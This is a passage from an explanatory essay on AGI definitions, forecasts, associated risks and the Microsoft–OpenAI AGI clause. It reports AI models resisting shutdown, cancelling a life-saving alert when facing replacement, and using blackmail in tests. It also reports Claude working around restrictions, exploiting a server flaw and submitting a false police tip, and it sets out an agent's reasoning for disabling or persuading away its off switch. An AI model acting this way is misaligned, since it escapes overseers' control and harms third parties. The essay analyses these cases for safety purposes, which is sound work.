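The table shows how much later than the lenient forecaster's date the AI would reach each threshold. The last column uses METR's original 2025 estimate that the horizon doubles every seven months.

| Finish line | Extra doublings | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks at 50% | 0 | None | None |
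| Nearly all tasks at 50% | 4.3 | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Most tasks at 99% | 11 | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |
| Nearly all tasks at 99% | 15.3 | 5.1 years | 8.9 years |

In this example, reliability accounts for more of the delay than breadth does. The faster AI improves, the less the definition changes the forecast date. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the gap would shrink from 5.1 years to 2.7.

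The weakest assumption is that the odds of success keep improving at the same rate all the way to 99%. If an AI always fails 2% of tasks, however short, its success rate will never exceed 98% and the strict forecaster's date will never come. The example also ignores physical work, and it extrapolates the curve to a strict threshold that corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 165 years of full-time human work, which nobody could measure.

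The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought this would require from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called it unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

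Kokotajlo's group now prefers to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August, that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also gives a threshold of 32, from the group's more complicated model. Using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months, while a doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings it forward by about six. The choice of threshold matters less here than the speed of progress, so people who disagree about the date should mostly argue about the speed.

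### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The best-known evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from a fall 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor".

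| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| What unaided machines can do | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Both questions included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

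The 69-year gap is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation then or soon afterward. Some jobs may need more than the sum of their tasks, but it is hard to see why fitting the tasks together would take another 69 years. A similar gap appeared in an earlier round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers gave full automation of labor a 50% chance within 122 years, more than 60 years after their date for all tasks.

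Grace and colleagues don't know why the occupation and task questions produced different forecasts, but they suggest several possible reasons. Respondents to the occupation question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Also, only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

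Or they may have ignored the instruction about adoption. This is an easy mistake, and Sarma and colleagues seem to have made it in their own report for RAND, which describes full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

The wording of the question also had a large effect on the forecast date, even when the definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half for its chance of being feasible by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 under the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

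The 2047 date is easy to misread because it is the year in which an average reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If half of the respondents gave a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50%, even though no respondent gave that figure. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

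These results are therefore good evidence that wording can move expert forecasts by decades, but they don't reliably show how much harder one definition is to meet than another. A more specific survey question could reduce this problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of the tasks in a standard database of occupations. That wording specifies which tasks count, how many are enough and whom to compare machines with.

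The 2023 forecasts are already out of date. Respondents thought that AI would need 27 years for an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked proof for one in less than three years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a similar milestone. These errors about mathematics don't necessarily mean that researchers' forecasts for surgeons or truck drivers were wrong.

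### Metaculus's weaker and stronger questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two questions about AGI that use lists of tests instead of a general definition. One of them, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences and the mathematics section of the SAT, and to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

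The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), was written seven months later and is much harder to satisfy. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must pass a very demanding Turing test and use a robot body to assemble a detailed model car. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a set of academic exams, with at least 75% in every subject, and score 90% on a set of programming problems. The best models can probably pass the exams already, so the forecast mostly depends on when a system can pass the Turing test and assemble the car.

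| When | Median, weaker question | Median, stronger question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | About 4 years |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | About 6 years |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | About 3 years |

Both medians moved later during 2025. By the second half of 2026, the stronger question's median had moved most of the way back, but the weaker question's median was still close to its October 2025 level. Earlier in 2026, the stronger question's median was September 2032 in March, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, and the weaker question's was as late as June 2028 in June, on Metaculus. The gap between the two was widest when forecasters expected slower progress and narrowest in the latest figures, which fits the shared-curve example. However, the two questions don't have exactly the same forecasters, and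 the medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. On the stronger question, the middle half of the latest forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will appear, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the weaker question's date gives January 2030, ten months before the stronger question's date for a "general" AI. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. But the order is possible, because a system could be far better than people at thinking before it had robotic hands good enough to build the car.

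### What the public forecasts predict

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gives separate dates for two kinds of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*).

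Shane Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", according to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*. Frontier Voices' profile *Shane Legg* describes Hassabis's standard as stricter than minimal AGI. Hassabis wants a system that keeps learning after release, plans over years, and doesn't fail at easy problems in a field where it solves hard ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI. In October 2024 he wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. He defined it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks, and he compared many copies of it to a country of geniuses in a data center.

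The earliest forecast date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) predicted a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

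| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Legg | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis | AGI, by his stricter standard | Could arrive by about 2031 |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
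| LeCun | Machines that surpass humans wherever humans are intelligent | Eventually, but not by training on text alone |

Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts seem to be about three years apart, but most of the difference disappears if we compare their dates for similar definitions of AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's forecast puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034, close to Hassabis's date.

Legg and the AI Futures Project both give roughly even odds of reaching a milestone by about 2028, but Legg's milestone requires the abilities of a typical person, while the AI Futures Project's requires abilities beyond those of the best experts. Legg's forecast is also about a year older, so it predates the rapid progress in 2026.

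The entries in the last column are also different kinds of statement. Amodei's "as early as 2026" is the early end of a range. He added that it could take much longer, so his statement is compatible with a 50% date several years later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of superhuman AI, was open to a similar misreading. Many readers took the year in the title as a median forecast, and Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was only the single most likely year. If the chance of AGI is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each year after that, the most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030.

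In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034 in January. This exaggerates the delay, because 2027 was never the median. The article was also badly out of date, since by August Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was less than two and a half years away.

Forecasters also make different assumptions about politics. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who expects strict regulation could agree with the group about the technology and still give a much later date.

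Todd recommends asking about narrower milestones instead of AGI, such as AI that can automate AI research, most remote work, or the production of its own chips and solar panels. These milestones can arrive in any order, and each has different consequences. They also make real disagreements easier to see. In early 2026 Todd gave AI about a 25% chance of automating AI research before 2029, whereas the AI Futures Project now thinks it will probably do so in 2027. Some of that difference must come from evidence that appeared between the two forecasts, but very little comes from the definition.

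### What people would still disagree about

If everyone forecast when Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be 50% likely to exist, Legg and Hassabis would probably give similar dates, and nobody would confuse Amodei's earliest date with a median. People who expect AI to transform the economy slowly could also stop arguing with people who expect its abilities to grow quickly, because both may be right. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that most people had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and coding. For example, most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Most were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

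A shared definition would not settle whether language models can reach AGI. LeCun thinks they can't, so he and the AI Futures Project would disagree about the path of progress even if they agreed on what counts as AGI. According to Voss, François Chollet argued in 2024 that the focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Voss also reports a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

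That survey is weaker evidence than it looks because "current approaches" is as vague as AGI. Besides training larger models on more text, developers train models by trial and error, let them reason for longer, and give them tools and memory. Todd argued in early 2025 that all of these methods would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Skeptics who expected progress in mathematics to stall were wrong, but there is much weaker evidence of progress in learning from experience and in physical work, the abilities LeCun considers most important. It would be strong evidence against LeCun's view if a language model with no major change in design learned a new job over several months, as a person does. Rapid progress in mathematics and coding with little improvement in learning from experience or physical work would support his view.

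People who accept that current methods could work still disagree about how fast. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. They work in the same group and use the same definition, data and model, although each chooses some of the model's inputs. Lifland gave later dates partly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. In August, a reader pointed out that the two forecasts were not converging, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

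New evidence did more than a common definition to bring the forecasters into agreement. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. METR's estimate is uncertain, so they may have moved their forecasts too far. But they kept forecasting the same milestone, so readers can tell that they changed their minds about the speed of progress and not about the definition of AGI.

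## Which risks does each definition bring into view?

The definition people choose affects which dangers they prepare for and when they expect them. Toner suggests replacing the term AGI with specific milestones and gives a consequence for each. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as people could cause massive job losses that nobody can reverse. AI that no longer needed humans for energy or chips could dispense with them. Preparing for one of these does little about the others. Better unemployment benefits, for example, won't help anyone shut down an AI system.

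Some links between definitions and risks are logical, because any system that met the definition would create the conditions for the risk. Other links exist only because the people who favor a definition also happen to worry about a particular risk. A planner who mistakes the second kind of link for the first may prepare for the wrong risk.

### Economic value: job loss and concentrated power

Anyone who uses the OpenAI Charter's definition will worry about job loss first, because an AI that outperforms people at most paid work gives employers a reason to replace them. Job loss nearly follows from the definition, although customers' preferences and rising demand may protect some jobs.

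Concentrated power is a separate risk. Suppose workers in an economy earn 60 a year, and AI takes over half of their work. If one company controls the AI, it might charge 25 for work that used to cost 30, so buyers save only 5. If many companies offer equally good AI, competition might push the price down to 3, so buyers save 27. Workers lose 30 in both cases, but only a monopoly produces an enormously rich company. The Charter's definition covers what AI can do but not who owns it, so we can't use it to predict which case will occur.

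In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that they don't want a few companies, governments or individuals to hold most of the power, and that they aim to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also think that automating everything would be dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. Some of the work they favor is economic and political, such as making AI affordable, sharing the gains, and building institutions that help society adapt. They compare these institutions to the seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests that made cars safe enough for everyone to use.

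Wide access may spread power less than Altman and Pachocki hope. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that AI companies could choose which positions their models argue for, and would gain influence this way even if everyone had equal access. If everyone on Earth had a personal AGI from the same company, that company's choices would affect all of them. Altman and Pachocki also support open ecosystems and public oversight, which would probably reduce this problem more than a lower price would.

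Economic measures can also miss dangerous abilities that have little market value. Writing malware, forging evidence and designing pathogens make up a tiny share of legal paid work. An AI could go from incompetent to expert at all three while its score on a test like GDPval hardly changed.

### Reliability: accidents and misplaced trust

People who judge AI by Marcus's standard worry first about mistakes and about organizations relying on a system before it is ready. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, warn that overestimating AI "risks misallocating trust, responsibility, and authority". They cite medical research in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes in the data. That accuracy is a bad sign, because a model that gets the right answer without the information it should need is probably using a shortcut that may fail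 on the next group of patients.

For Marcus, this danger comes from systems that fall short of AGI, and reaching AGI would reduce it. Under most other definitions, reaching the threshold creates the danger. The safety work Marcus would favor includes testing rare cases, checking results independently, and building systems that decline tasks they can't do.

However, a more reliable AI can cause more harm if people trust it enough to stop checking its work. Suppose an AI processes 10,000 insurance claims and gets 10% of them wrong. The staff know this, so they check every claim and catch 95% of the 1,000 errors, which leaves 50. A newer AI gets only 1% wrong, so the staff stop checking, and all 100 errors get through, twice as many as before.

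Reliability is also a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If an AI has a 10% chance of breaking into any given company's network, a criminal who tries 30 companies has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. This AI is far too unreliable to count as AGI by Marcus's definition, but it would still be useful to the criminal.

### LeCun's case for safety by design

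LeCun is confident about safety even though he expects machines to surpass people eventually. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants, or to PhD students who may be smarter than their adviser. Even if AI systems solve individual problems better than we do, he says, "we will still be their boss", because we will tell them what to work on.

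LeCun argues that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone. The best chess programs beat every human player and have no goals outside the game. People compete for status and territory partly because of how they evolved, and a machine with a different history need not share those drives.

He also argues that engineers can build "objective-driven" systems with guardrails. In the planning part of this design, which the interview explains, someone specifies a target state and the system uses its world model to search for a sequence of actions that should lead to it. A guardrail would be a condition that every plan has to meet. For example, a kitchen robot's target might be to have soup on the table, and its guardrail might be never to carry a hot pan within a meter of a person. If the shortest route passes that close to a child, the robot takes another route.

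This could be safer than training a language model on examples of good behavior. LeCun points out that a model trained on experts' answers to common questions may still answer rarer ones with nonsense. Safety training presumably has the same gap. A guardrail that applied to every plan would also work in unfamiliar situations, as long as the world model predicted them correctly.

But correct prediction is hard. LeCun wants world models to leave out details that they can't predict, and a guardrail can't protect against something the model leaves out. If the robot's model ignores the chance that a door will open, the robot may carry the pan into someone coming through the door.

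LeCun also wants future systems to estimate how reliable their own predictions are, which could help a robot stop when it is unsure. In the interview, however, he suggests that a system unsure what an action will do should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He compares this with babies who learn about gravity by throwing toys from their highchairs. This works well with toys, but a robot holding a hot pan would need a guardrail against such experiments.

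### Why a system without ambition might resist shutdown

The usual objection to LeCun is that a system can seek power as a means to some other goal, even if power is not a goal in itself. Suppose an AI agent has to finish a report by Friday. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but its operator has a 20% chance of switching it off on Wednesday. Its overall chance of finishing is 72% (0.8 × 0.9) if it leaves the off switch alone and 90% if it disables the switch. An agent whose only objective is to finish the report should therefore disable the switch.

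The same reasoning applies to a translation, a bridge design or a fundraising campaign, because a machine that is off can't finish any of them. Extra money and computing power would also help with nearly all of them. Capable systems with very different goals can therefore have the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources.

LeCun's design suggests that the agent's objective was badly written. Designers don't have to build a system that pursues one goal and ignores everything else. They could add a guardrail against disabling the switch, and the agent would have to settle for a 72% chance. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all intelligent systems must seek power, because the argument for power-seeking applies only to systems with certain objectives.

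However, an agent that can't touch the switch might still persuade the operator not to use it. If that cut the chance of shutdown to 5%, the agent's chance of finishing would rise to 85.5%. The designers could forbid persuasion too, but then they would have to anticipate every other method. They could instead write a general rule against reducing the operator's control, but the world model would have to detect every form of lost control. It isn't obvious whether an unusually optimistic progress report would count as a loss of control. A more capable planner would also be better at finding methods the rule didn't cover.

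Experiments give some support to both sides. Fortune (2025) describes a test in which AI models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved a company executive's life. Most of the models cancelled it when they faced replacement and their goal conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived", so the result shows that models can act this way but not how often they would.

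Anthropic traced Claude's use of blackmail in related tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If this is right, Claude was probably imitating stories rather than reasoning that shutdown would interfere with its goals. That fits LeCun's view that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to survive. The explanation is less encouraging about control, because Anthropic never meant to teach Claude the behavior. In later case studies, Anthropic found models acting against users' instructions in other ways, such as protecting another model or steering a human coworker.

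LeCun's case also offers little help with current AI, because the leading systems are language models rather than the planners he wants to build. He has regarded language models as uncontrollable but too weak to be a threat. Calling them weak is harder now that they can prove famous conjectures and break into servers. His ideas about safety are also independent of his objection to the word "general", since someone could agree that human intelligence is specialized and still expect the guardrails to fail.

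### Superintelligence and the problem of supervision

People who take superintelligence as their threshold usually worry about losing control of it. This worry follows partly from the definition, because if an AI outperforms people at virtually everything, nobody can check its work by doing the same work better. Software can still check a formal proof, but not a plan to reorganize a country's hospitals, so the officials in charge might have to rely on the AI's own explanation of why the plan is good.

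One solution is to use AI to check AI. Altman and Pachocki expect AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and they think researchers will need its help to make enough progress on alignment. How well this works depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an AI produces 100 dangerous errors. An independent checker that catches 90% of them leaves 10. A checker trained in much the same way might miss half of them for the same reason the first AI made them. If it catches 90% of the rest, 55 errors remain.

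This is a good reason to develop independent ways of checking AI's work before they are urgently needed, and to be able to slow down. Altman and Pachocki support an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development so safety work can keep pace.

People would lose control of a superintelligence only if it acted against what they want, which isn't part of the definition. Most definitions also cover only thinking, so a superintelligence might still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories. Toner's self-sufficient AI would not. Until then, this dependence may not protect people much, because the AI could pay or persuade them to do the work.

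The main drawback of focusing on superintelligence is that it can make weaker systems seem safe. Two cases from 2026 show why they aren't.

### A false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

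Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned about it from Anthropic nearly 12 weeks later.

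Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is almost the opposite of Marcus's requirement that an AI admit what it can't do. It also resembles the shutdown example, because Claude treated a limit as an obstacle to its task.

But there is no sign that Claude was seeking power. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about more serious incidents in its cybersecurity tests, which it reported in July and September. In those cases, the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, never hid evidence or coordinated with other agents, and sometimes tried to stop. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still attacked. A system can evidently do harm by pursuing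 an assigned task too far, even if it isn't seeking power.

Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact. It has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behavior. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. One incident in 100 runs would be much more alarming than one in ten million.

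Claude Haiku 4.5 is not a superintelligence, nor is it an AGI by the Charter's definition or Marcus's. At most it would count as an Emerging AGI, the level Morris and colleagues gave the chatbots of 2023. Yet it sent police a false tip about a murder when given only an internet connection and a loosely specified job.

### AI that out-persuades experts

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a more impressive ability, persuasion, in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated how much they agreed with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with either a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

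The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. They later spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
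|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI averaged 294 words per message and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage in speed than in quality.

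In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 6.6 pence. But the effects mostly faded. In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

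None of these models met the Charter's or Marcus's definition of AGI, or LeCun's definition of SAI. Chen and colleagues would probably call some of them AGI, but for their breadth rather than their skill at persuasion. Yet they were arguably superhuman at persuading people by text. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people in the first two experiments, and none of the estimates was higher than the AI's. Salespeople or politicians might have done better, and so might people who already knew the person they were talking to.

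The risks a reader sees in this study depend on their definition. Someone using the economic definition might notice that canvassers could lose their jobs. Someone concerned with concentrated power would think of elections, and someone concerned with superintelligence would think of an AI that persuades the people who audit it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that last risk, and one of their findings makes it more worrying. How strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Professional auditors would have more time and expertise than survey participants, but they shouldn't count on noticing false claims in conversation.

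Marcus's emphasis on reliability would help less here than one might expect, because the number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A company could therefore make its AI more truthful without making it less persuasive, and an accuracy test would not measure the AI's influence.

### An economic AGI that could not take over

A system could also meet an economic test without posing a risk of takeover. Suppose a company builds 500 separate programs that together outperform people at 60% of paid work, including driving, bookkeeping, cleaning and sales. Each program can work all day without help, but it does only one job and keeps no memory of it afterward. None is any good at computer security, AI research or long-term planning, so none could plan a takeover. On a lenient reading of the Charter, this collection is an AGI, and it could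 put millions of people out of work.

AI companies, however, are building general-purpose models rather than 500 separate programs. The same model that keeps a firm's accounts can also write software and argue about politics. Because companies currently build AI this way, a real system that met the Charter's definition would probably have several of the abilities needed to seize power, though the definition doesn't require them.

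Even the 500 programs would pose a milder control problem. If they did 60% of all paid work, switching them off would stop deliveries, payroll and much else. People might therefore keep running them despite serious faults, even if no program had resisted shutdown.

| Definition | First risk | Favored safety work | Blind spot | Link between definition and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Job loss | Tracking automation and sharing the gains | Dangerous abilities with little market value | Mostly logical, because AI that does the work better can replace workers |
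| Economic value | Concentrated power | Wide access, competition and public oversight | Suppliers' influence over users who have equal access | Mostly habit, because it depends on who owns the AI |
| Flexibility and reliability (Marcus) | Accidents and misplaced trust | Testing rare cases and checking results | Deliberate misuse, and excessive trust in systems that rarely fail | Logical, but for systems that fall short of the definition |
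| SAI (LeCun and co-authors) | Badly designed future systems | Objectives, world models and guardrails | Language models already in use | Habit, because the objection to "general" has no bearing on safety |
| Superintelligence | Supervisors who can't judge the AI's work | Independent ways of checking it | Human supervisors whom weaker AI can already mislead | Logical, except where checking is easy |
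| Superintelligence | Loss of human control | Alignment, and the ability to slow down or stop | Harm from weaker systems | Partly habit, because the AI would also have to act against what people want |

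## What happens when a promise, contract or law depends on AGI?

From 2019 to 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Few other agreements have made so much money depend on the term. The two companies changed the definition, then changed who would decide whether it had been met, and finally removed it from the deal.

### The Microsoft clause

In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". The deal would not cover AGI. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and that licensing some of its technologies would pay for the effort to build AGI.

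The announcement described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Its 36 pages instead define AGI in almost exactly the Charter's words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A system that had mastered physics, law and musical composition but could do no manual work might meet the announcement's definition of AGI but not the contract's.

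OpenAI also claimed the right to decide when it had reached AGI, and it stood to gain from declaring that it had. Fortune (2024) quotes the company's rule that "the board determines when we've attained AGI", after which the new system would fall outside Microsoft's license.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, or about $100 billion (The Information, December 2024, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to wording much like the Charter's, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

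Profit is a strange measure of intelligence because it depends on competitors. A new model that earned OpenAI $20 billion a year would reach the required $100 billion in five years, but the same model would need 25 years if rivals released equally good ones and competition cut its profit to $4 billion a year. The profit test made more sense as a contract term than as a definition. Microsoft's main worry was presumably that OpenAI would declare AGI early and leave the partnership, and the test prevented that until OpenAI had a system good enough to pay its investors what it had promised them.

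In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that the final decision would belong to an independent panel of experts (OpenAI, 2025). The verdict mattered less than before, because Microsoft now had rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. But a positive verdict would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights and, if it came before 2030, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

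The announcement didn't specify who would choose the experts or what test they would use. The experts would have had to settle questions the Charter leaves open, and a lot of money would have depended on each answer. Siegler's *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales at 20%. If annual sales were $50 billion, a verdict one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion.

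OpenAI and Microsoft had both already expressed doubt that AGI would arrive at a single moment. The Decoder points out that in March 2025 OpenAI called the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". A month earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed claims of reaching an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

The panel arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its license through 2032 but lost exclusivity. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and Siegler concluded that a date had replaced it. Siegler thinks the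 real purpose of the new deal was to let OpenAI sell its models through Amazon.

| Terms | Test for AGI | What would change once AGI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's wording | The new system would fall outside Microsoft's license |
| 2023 (as reported) | Similar wording, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion for investors | Same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Revenue share and exclusivity would end, and research rights might end early |
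| April 2026 | None | Nothing, because the terms run to fixed dates |

A fixed date such as 2032 is a much better contract term than AGI because the parties can't dispute whether it has arrived. But the original exclusion also had a public purpose, which was to keep the most powerful system OpenAI might ever build from passing automatically to a commercial partner. Microsoft now has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however capable they become. Under the October announcement, Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails". The April announcement doesn't mention guardrails, although the full contract may.

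### The Charter's promise to help a rival

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. Its Charter therefore promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

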